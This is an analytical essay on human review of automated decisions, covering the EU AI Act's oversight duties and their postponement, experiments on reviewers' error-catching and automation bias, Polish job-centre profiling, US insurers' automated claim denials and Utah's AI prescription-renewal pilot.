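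The second item is the weakest. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine. It could instead have required providers to show by testing that recruiters notice bad rankings, as the American medical device regulator asks manufacturers to test whether users can operate a device. A provider might claim to have met the awareness requirement with a warning at the top of the screen. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a warning changes anyone's behaviour.

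The American rules for train control systems are far more concrete than Article 14, and even cover the number of colours on a screen. Article 14 could hardly go into such detail, because it applies to everything from exam scoring to border control. But an inspector who thinks a hiring program is hard to oversee therefore has no numerical standard to cite.

### Whom the employer must assign

Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, the employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, and stop using it if there is reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. It must keep any of the program's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the program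 on them.

The list of what overseers need doesn't include time, although review under the GDPR is hardly meaningful without it. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, or that hurried oversight isn't effective, but it would have to win that argument in court. Article 26 also preserves the employer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so the employer largely decides how many overseers to assign.

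Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The employer could probably comply by having one trained recruiter who watches the rankings, can change them and can switch the program off. At ten minutes per CV, reading the top 50 takes about one working day, and reading all 2,000 would take about 42. The recruiter can override any ranking, but that doesn't help an applicant in 1,400th place whose CV nobody opens. GDPR Article 22 may help that applicant more, if a court treats the ranking itself as a decision, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's scores.

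The same is true of the woman who wanted a car loan. Annex III covers software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, but under the AI Act the lender with 5,000 applications a day could assign a few people to monitor the system instead of 105 to review the files. If the lender is a financial institution subject to EU internal governance rules, following those rules also fulfills its duty to monitor the system. This flexibility is defensible if Baum and Laux are right that having a person approve every decision isn't always safer than having someone monitor the system.

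The provider's instructions could make the employer's duty stricter. If they required recruiters to read a random sample of 100 low-ranked CVs, Article 26 would oblige the employer to do it. That would take about two working days and give the employer some idea of whom the program was missing. But providers compete for customers, and a product is cheaper to use if its instructions require less work. The Act thus leaves much of the content of the employer's duty to a company with a commercial reason to require little.

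Many deployers don't seem to realise that they have duties of their own. An adviser who helps them prepare writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* of repeatedly meeting the belief that these duties are "the vendor's job". McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint about the overseer is fair, but the one about enforcement goes too far, because the Act has authorities to enforce it and provides for large fines.

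A provider that breaks Article 14 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Agent Liability EU's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook* gives the same ceiling for deployers that break Article 26. For an employer with a turnover of €1 billion, 3% is €30 million, many times what it would cost to have someone read every CV. But the fine may not deter an employer from leaving 1,950 CVs unread, because doing so may not break either article.

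### Two people for a face match

The exception is remote biometric identification. This means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, gait or other biometric data with a database. A passport gate that only checks a traveller against her own passport photo doesn't count. When a remote system reports a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

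Here nothing happens unless people act. Suppose a system wrongly identifies 100 people, and a single checker would confirm 20 of those matches. If two checkers made mistakes independently, they would both confirm only four. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and goes along, the number stays close to 20, so the word "separately" matters a great deal. Even separate checkers will sometimes make the same mistake, because some people look alike.

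However, the two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore drop the Act's strictest review mandate where people may need it most, since a wrong match there can deprive someone of their liberty.

Police who use such a system on recorded footage to search for a suspect still need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making an initial identification from objective evidence. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on" the system's output. The same wording has caused much trouble in Article 22, and a nominal reviewer might satisfy it here too.

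### The move to December 2027

None of these oversight duties applies yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official text of the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), is dated 8 July. It came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR.

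The IAPP reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause. Their lobbying is weaker evidence of what companies think about human review than the American railroads' opposition to the train crew rule. The postponed duties also cover data quality and technical documentation, among other things, and companies could fairly complain that the Commission's guidance was late.

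According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the duties will apply to systems that reach the market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider that releases its hiring program in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties, while a rival that releases a similar one in January 2028 has to comply.

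As in the game with two lenders, a rule that covers only some firms puts those firms at a disadvantage. The disadvantage should shrink over time, because few companies can sell the same AI software for years without major changes. Until then, providers have a reason to rush to release products before the deadline and to keep later updates small.

The delay also leaves the Act's approach to oversight untested. No authority has yet had the power to fine an employer for using untrained overseers, and no court has had to decide how much oversight is "effective". If the CJEU takes as long as it did with Article 22, its first ruling on Article 14 will come in 2033. For now, evidence on whether such duties work has to come from experiments with reviewers and from older rules in other fields.

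### The unfinished standard

Companies are still waiting for a technical standard on human oversight. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A provider that follows the oversight standard will have little reason to do more, so the standard may largely determine what Article 14 means in practice.

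In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) lists the missing standards among the reasons for the delay to the law. By then, only one harmonised standard had been published, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems.

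The oversight standard, EN 18229-3, is still a draft. Oversight was first covered alongside logging and transparency in a broader document, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. In March 2026 it shared a separate part with transparency, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By the summer it had its own part. Germany's public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

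CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to save time on AI standards. It lets them skip the formal vote after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it for the oversight standard, a weakness pointed out in the consultation could remain in the first edition, and providers that followed that edition would still benefit from the legal presumption.

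DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector. It may therefore specify what a hiring program must show a recruiter, but it can hardly specify how many CVs the recruiter should read in an hour. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already written a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, but authorities in other countries don't have to follow it.

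## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A law that requires a person to review every decision rests on the assumption that reviewers will remove more errors than they add. Simple arithmetic shows that this assumption can easily be wrong.

### When a careful reviewer makes things worse

Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every file, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. That fixes six errors and leaves 14, but it also adds about ten new ones among the 980 correct decisions. The lender ends up with about 24 errors, compared with 20 if the reviewer had approved every file unread.

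Review reduces the number of errors only if:

catch rate × error rate > wrongful override rate × share of decisions that are correct

In the example, reviewers correct the software's errors in 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.6%, of all decisions and wrongly override it in 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.98%. The catch rate is 30 times the wrongful override rate, but it would have to be more than 49 times as high for review to reduce total errors, because the software makes 49 correct decisions for every error.

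The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. Here is the same reviewer with four different machines:

| Errors per 1,000 decisions without review | Errors with review | Wrongful override rate above which review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 3.3% |
| 50 | about 45 | 1.6% |
| 20 | about 24 | 0.6% |
| 5 | about 13 | 0.15% |

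This reviewer breaks even when the machine is wrong about 3.2% of the time. In practice, the catch rate may also fall as machines improve, if developers fix the obvious errors first and leave the subtle ones.

The condition counts all errors equally, but a law doesn't have to. Suppose the lender reviews only refusals. A correct override gives a loan to someone who deserved one, and a wrong override gives a loan to someone who will probably default. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a bad loan, six correct overrides outweigh ten wrong ones, by 12 to 10. A legislator might accept that trade, but the lender, which loses money on the bad loans, probably wouldn't.

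### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an employee who approves a lender's automated refusals.

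On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results usually vary). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. So a company can truthfully say that AI helps its staff even if the AI would do better without them.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks:

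| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human underwriters may be poor at judging when to overrule software on car loans. Lending resembles the hotel-review task more than the bird task, because software chose more profitable loans than human underwriters did in the randomized experiment on car loans.

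These averages combine widely varying results, mostly from laboratory tasks, and some of the participants were students or online workers with little at stake. The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. If the pattern still holds, newer systems have probably made it worse for reviewers, because machines now outperform people at many more tasks.

Automation bias can exist even where AI helps a great deal. In a hospital experiment, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI cases, with and without AI. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers linked 45.5% of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That is about 16 errors per 1,000 readings in which the AI apparently misled the clinician. Those errors don't justify removing the AI, but they show that the clinicians were a poor check on it.

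An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn when to ignore an algorithm's advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The article also mentions successes, such as drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time and users who easily spotted false statements by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users often knew the right answer already, whereas a loan reviewer usually doesn't.

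### Recruiters who knew the software was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the experiments most relevant to EU law, with people who hire and lend for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants did arithmetic for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much borrowed money to pay back.

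In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of their picks had done. One group chose unaided. A second got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate.

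The warning made little difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the biased program as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI, lost that preference with the fair program, and favoured men with the biased one. The fair program did not remove their bias about nationality.

The professionals rejected much of the program's useful advice, though they still picked up its prejudice. Even when the program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

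This matters for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias. The experiment tested a warning about discrimination rather than automation bias, but it gives little reason to expect much from a notice at the top of a screen. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house group for policy experiments, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

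I am more cautious about that conclusion because the biased program was also somewhat better at predicting who would do well, so the professionals had a financial reason to follow it. Real recruiters may have one too. More importantly, the professionals saw only the kinds of facts that the programs could use, so they couldn't improve on the software in the most obvious way, by finding out more. A real recruiter can phone a former employer, and a loan officer can ask the woman who wants a car loan why she missed a payment.

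The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their job as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, which makes it hard for a reviewer to tell good overrides from bad ones.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports an American experiment in which people followed the AI's advice more than in the European one. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. Without advice, participants chose evenly between the groups, but when a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The results may differ because of the participants or the way the advice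 appeared. In both experiments, though, people followed biased advice that they could have rejected.

### What job centre clerks did in Poland

Laboratory participants know that nobody will lose a job or a benefit if they choose badly. Public records, notably Poland's, show what officials do when the consequences are real.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a clerk filled in a form of 24 questions, and each answer earned between 0 and 8 points. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile and more than 59 in the third, which was for people the system rated hardest to employ. Every woman got one point for her sex, and anyone who had registered mainly for health insurance got four.

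People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, including training and apprenticeships. Those in the third were shut out of most programmes in practice, and the researchers estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

According to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), the designers meant the program to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. Yet the clerks questioned fewer than 1% of its recommendations, according to earlier research cited in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*. That limits how many errors they can have corrected openly. Clerks who overrode 1% of the program's results could have fixed at most a tenth of its errors if it put 10% of people in the wrong profile, but in theory all of them if it was wrong about only 1%. Without the error rate, we can't tell from the override rate what share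 of the errors they caught.

A high opinion of the program probably doesn't explain why clerks agreed with it so often. The Polish labour ministry surveyed 327 job centres in 2016, and Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that 44.6% said profiling didn't help them direct support better. More than half found the system too inflexible.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, asked why clerks who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They found that this was partly due to government policy and how each office was run. One likely obstacle was that the system, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes, recorded every override and made the clerk type a justification, while agreeing with the computer took no such effort.

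But the clerks weren't as passive as the figure suggests. Many treated the computer's answer as final, but others adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted, presumably by choosing interview answers that produced the right score. These adjustments would not count as overrides. After the questionnaire began to circulate online, some unemployed people also gave answers that would put them in the third profile, so that the job centre would lose interest in them while they kept their health insurance.

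So the most quoted number about Polish profiling understates how much people influenced the results. The unrecorded changes weren't necessarily improvements, and nobody can check them. A clerk who helps a sympathetic client may leave a less likeable one with the computer's answer.

The clerks' power to overrule individual results had not dealt with the problem. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the system, and the government abolished profiling the following June. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) credits the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group whose long campaign persuaded the country's human rights commissioner to bring the case.

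Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did much better than the Polish clerks, overriding many of their algorithm's errors. They used a risk score to help screen calls about possible abuse, and were less likely to follow it when the computer had displayed a wrong one. This was true even when an override required a supervisor's approval, so extra effort can't fully explain what happened in Poland. A more likely explanation is that the American staff knew what the caller had just said, which the score didn't take into account, while the Polish clerks were mostly looking at a form they had filled in themselves.

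*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) lists four influences on how officials oversee automated decision systems, namely technology, policy, organisation and professionalism. If this is right, two agencies could use the same software under the same review mandate and get very different results.

### How reviewers lose the skill

The worry that supervising a machine erodes a reviewer's skills dates back to at least 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the problem an "irony of automation".

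Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish endoscopy centres began using it in some examinations to highlight possible growths. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. They also measured how well doctors worked without the software, not how well they noticed its mistakes. But a doctor who misses more growths when working alone will probably also miss more of the growths that the software misses.

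Even a modest loss of skill can cancel the benefit of review. The reviewer at the start of this section cut the machine's errors from 50 to about 45 per 1,000 decisions. If that reviewer's catch rate falls from 30% to 20%, about 50 errors remain, and the lender is paying for review that no longer reduces errors.

Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because a reviewer has to follow a long chain of actions instead of checking one score. They describe experienced programmers who take shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Some of their other evidence is weaker, including programmers' own accounts of boredom and an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. That finding doesn't show that those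 people would review loans badly.

They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, and reviewers will find its errors even harder to see. This prediction is plausible but still needs testing.

The way a tool presents its help may also affect whether reviewers catch its errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on tools that gave them direct answers instead of helping them think. When such a tool later made errors, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious ones. An agency that judged the tool by its first few months would see the time it saved but not the errors people later missed.

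Practice helps reviewers catch errors, but they still miss some. The World Economic Forum article on oversight recommends that people who work with AI regularly do the job without it, as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55%, even though they had the information they needed to catch a fault in the automation.

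### What improves review

Employers can try to raise the catch rate, lower the wrongful override rate, or both. Researchers have proposed far more ways to do this than they have measured.

One way to help reviewers catch errors is to make them decide before they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people who see an answer first tend to stay close to it. Deciding first also leaves a record of the reviewer's own judgment. They don't estimate how many more errors reviewers would catch this way.

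Suppose reviewers working alone are right 90% of the time, and the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, they will disagree with it in 18 of the 20 cases it got wrong, but also in 98 of the 980 it got right. Someone must then recheck 116 files to find the 18 real errors. If the recheck is right 90% of the time, about 14 errors remain. If it is right only 80% of the time, about 25 remain, which is more than the software made alone.

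This method also takes as long as doing the work by hand, so the lender gives up most of the time it hoped to save. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people seem to dislike systems that force them to think. An employer who asks staff which system they prefer may therefore pick the one that makes them less careful.

Another method is to plant known errors among the real files and count how many each reviewer catches. This measures the catch rate directly, which an override rate can't do. If a reviewer misses too many, the employer can order a break, a change of task or more training. Small tests are imprecise, however. A reviewer who catches 15 of 50 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%.

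A reviewer who rejected every decision would catch all the planted errors, so the lender must also plant correct decisions to measure wrongful overrides. It must plant many more correct decisions than errors, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides 1% of them will do so only about three times in 300. Reviewers might still learn to recognise the planted files. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews.

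Lighter caseloads, regular breaks and rotation between tasks are the most obvious remedies for tired reviewers, but also the easiest to cut when a rival is cheaper. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which would be a warning sign that reviewers have stopped reading. They also suggest removing targets that reward output and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from. I don't know of a good estimate of how much any of these measures reduces errors in lending or hiring. A large employer could easily test lighter caseloads by giving some reviewers half as many files.

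Explanations have been more disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference on average. Spatola cites an analysis that found explanations useful under some conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to check. A reviewer with twenty seconds per file has no time to check and little reason to. In the American hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations, a small gain compared with how strongly the AI had influenced them.

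Sometimes it is easier to fix the machine than to rely on reviewers to catch its errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender from the program's calculations did more to make hiring even-handed than telling professionals that the program discriminated. But this only works for known faults, and reviewers may discover new ones.

The most promising method is to send reviewers only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose the lender's software flags the 100 least certain decisions in every 1,000, and these contain 15 of its 20 errors. The original reviewer, who catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions, increased the number of errors by reading all 1,000 files. If the same reviewer reads only the flagged files, the total falls from 20 errors to about 16.

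The time saved allows a more thorough review of each flagged file. A lender with 5,000 applications a day would have 500 flagged files, and 32 reviewers could spend thirty minutes on each. Spending ten minutes on every application takes 105 reviewers. If the extra time doubled the catch rate to 60%, about 12 errors would remain.

Direct evidence for this approach is still limited. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. The MRI researchers considered a related idea, hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was likely to mislead. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated the figure from their existing data and didn't test the idea on new clinicians.

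Selective referral also depends on the software flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the example, the software assigned high confidence to the other five wrong decisions, so no reviewer would see them. If all five involved applicants from one group, the lender might never notice. It would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged files and reopen any file when the applicant complains.

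A mandate that requires a person to approve every decision would largely rule out this arrangement. The lender could still give the flagged files more attention, but it would also have to pay people to review the other 4,500 a day. On those files, this reviewer would overturn about nine correct decisions for every one or two errors caught, unless they approved the files without reading them.

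## Doctors' sign-off: insurance denials and AI prescriptions

Software is putting pressure on two sign-off rules in American medicine: only a licensed professional may prescribe a drug, and in many cases only a clinician may deny coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary. Critics accuse health insurers of keeping the doctor's signature on denials while dropping most of the review behind it. Utah has begun to waive the prescribing rule openly, one company at a time.

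### Who may refuse to pay

American insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary, meaning that the patient's condition calls for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Software may still help with the review, but it can't rely only on data about groups of patients.

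The rule covers only refusals, so insurers can still automate approvals. This makes sense because wrongful refusals save an insurer money, which gives it even less reason than a lender to look for them.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, but the wording varies. Nebraska's law prohibits using an algorithm as the "sole" basis for a denial, a limit that can be evaded in the same way as "solely" in GDPR Article 22. Texas prohibits using software to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment. None of these laws, including California's, sets a minimum time for a review.

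These laws also leave large gaps, because state insurance law generally doesn't apply to the health plans that big employers fund themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to older people. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage do require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. California also allowed only clinicians to make such denials long before SB 1120. The two best-known disputes over automated denials therefore arose where sign-off rules already existed.

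### Three hundred thousand denials in a hundred hours

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that checks whether Cigna covers the procedure on each claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to deny. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

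Cigna answered that PxDx is simple sorting technology and not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine, cheap procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment. Part of this is reasonable. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain condition, a doctor can see the mismatch without studying the file. But then the doctor contributes only a signature, and the patient may still get the bill. The file might also have contained a reason for the mismatch, such as a second illness that the clinic forgot to put on the claim.

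SB 1120 seems to prohibit this practice when a denial depends on medical necessity, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But a regulator would first have to learn how long the doctors took, and in Cigna's case the public learned that from journalists. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Cigna is still fighting a California lawsuit over PxDx.

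### Staff who had to match the prediction

UnitedHealth is accused of giving its staff too little freedom to disagree with the software. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to a lawsuit his estate and others filed in 2023, UnitedHealthcare relied on the algorithm when it stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

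Potter describes the most damaging evidence, internal naviHealth documents that set employees a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. If projected stays average 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even a licensed employee with a complete file and enough time to review it would have had little authority to change the outcome.

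UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. SCHUFA defended its credit scores in much the same way. The target makes UnitedHealth's defence harder to believe, but a court still has to establish how strictly managers enforced the target.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, since its plan documents had said clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. By September 2026 the families had forced the company to hand over internal information, but no court had ruled on whether the algorithm was really making the coverage decisions. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class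 action.

The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint and covers only denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, patients appeal about 0.2% of denials, so 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 99,800 denials probably contain a smaller share of mistakes.

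The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme but cover far more people. In 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. Some won only because their doctors sent paperwork missing from the original request. But if even 30% of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 845,000 wrongful denials went uncorrected. An insurer that denies a request keeps the savings about nine times out of ten, so it has little financial reason to pay for careful review before the appeal.

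### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom requires doctors to get approval in advance. It handled fewer than 400,000 such requests in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 50 million. In January 2026, traditional Medicare began a programme in six states called WISeR, which tests advance approval for a few services it considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies screen the requests with AI and other tools, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one.

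The clinician requirement resembles California's, but the way Medicare pays the companies works against it. They earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse unnecessary treatment, so each company profits from refusals while employing the clinicians who are supposed to prevent wrongful ones. Medicare ties part of the payment to quality measures, and doctors can resubmit refused requests. These safeguards should help, but a flat fee per review would have removed the reward for refusing. It would also have rewarded speed, so Medicare would still have needed to check how carefully the clinicians worked.

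### How Utah waived the prescribing rule

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for a single company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, asked to renew prescriptions. Doctronic and the office signed a contract in October 2025, published as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service opened to patients the following January.

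A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers the chatbot's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The software compares the prescription with a national database, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The contract listed 192 drugs, and the state has since removed two.

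The contract reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. If the software handled 10,000 renewals a month and got 1% of them wrong, the monthly check would include five to ten of the 100 mistakes, and those patients would probably already have the drugs.

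Every AI renewal carries a doctor's name, but under the contract, the state's licensing division won't discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* nevertheless presents the name as putting "an accountable practitioner behind every order." The patient can still sue, and the state requires the company to carry malpractice insurance or cover such claims itself.

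Sparing the doctor is fair, since a doctor who never saw the request would otherwise be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. But it also weakens the pressure that a sign-off rule relies on, and after the first phase most of that pressure will fall on the company and its insurer.

### What the first five months showed

The state published its first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

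Out of 1,000 requests, then, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would stop about 65 of them. Reviewers who clicked through files as fast as Cigna's doctors would be unlikely to stop so many, so this looks like real review. It is less clear how much harm the review prevented. In its early reports to the state, Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure later.

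Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, but not the renewals the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. A second physician might not have approved some of those renewals.

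Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the chatbot had collected. They could notice a worrying answer, but they couldn't see anything the chatbot had failed to ask about. They also knew that the software had recommended renewal, which encourages automation bias. The state has since started an independent review. The main evidence published before the launch was a study of 500 telehealth consultations by company scientists, which tested diagnosis and treatment plans rather than refills.

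Small samples are also a problem, because the mistakes that matter most are rare. If the software makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals, the first 250 have only about a 22% chance of including one. The state has partly fixed this by now requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 renewals before it can move to the second phase. If these groups match the nine categories on the drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals and have about an 89% chance of encountering such a mistake, though the chance within any one group is still about 22%.

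### The board's objection and the federal regulator's silence

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after its launch. Speaking for himself in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's head, family physician Alan Smith, said that patients' conditions have often changed when they return after six months. The drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems.

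The state refused one day after the letter's date. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. This is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't justify the later phases, which test whether that review can end. The state has since formed a working group with the board to discuss new proposals.

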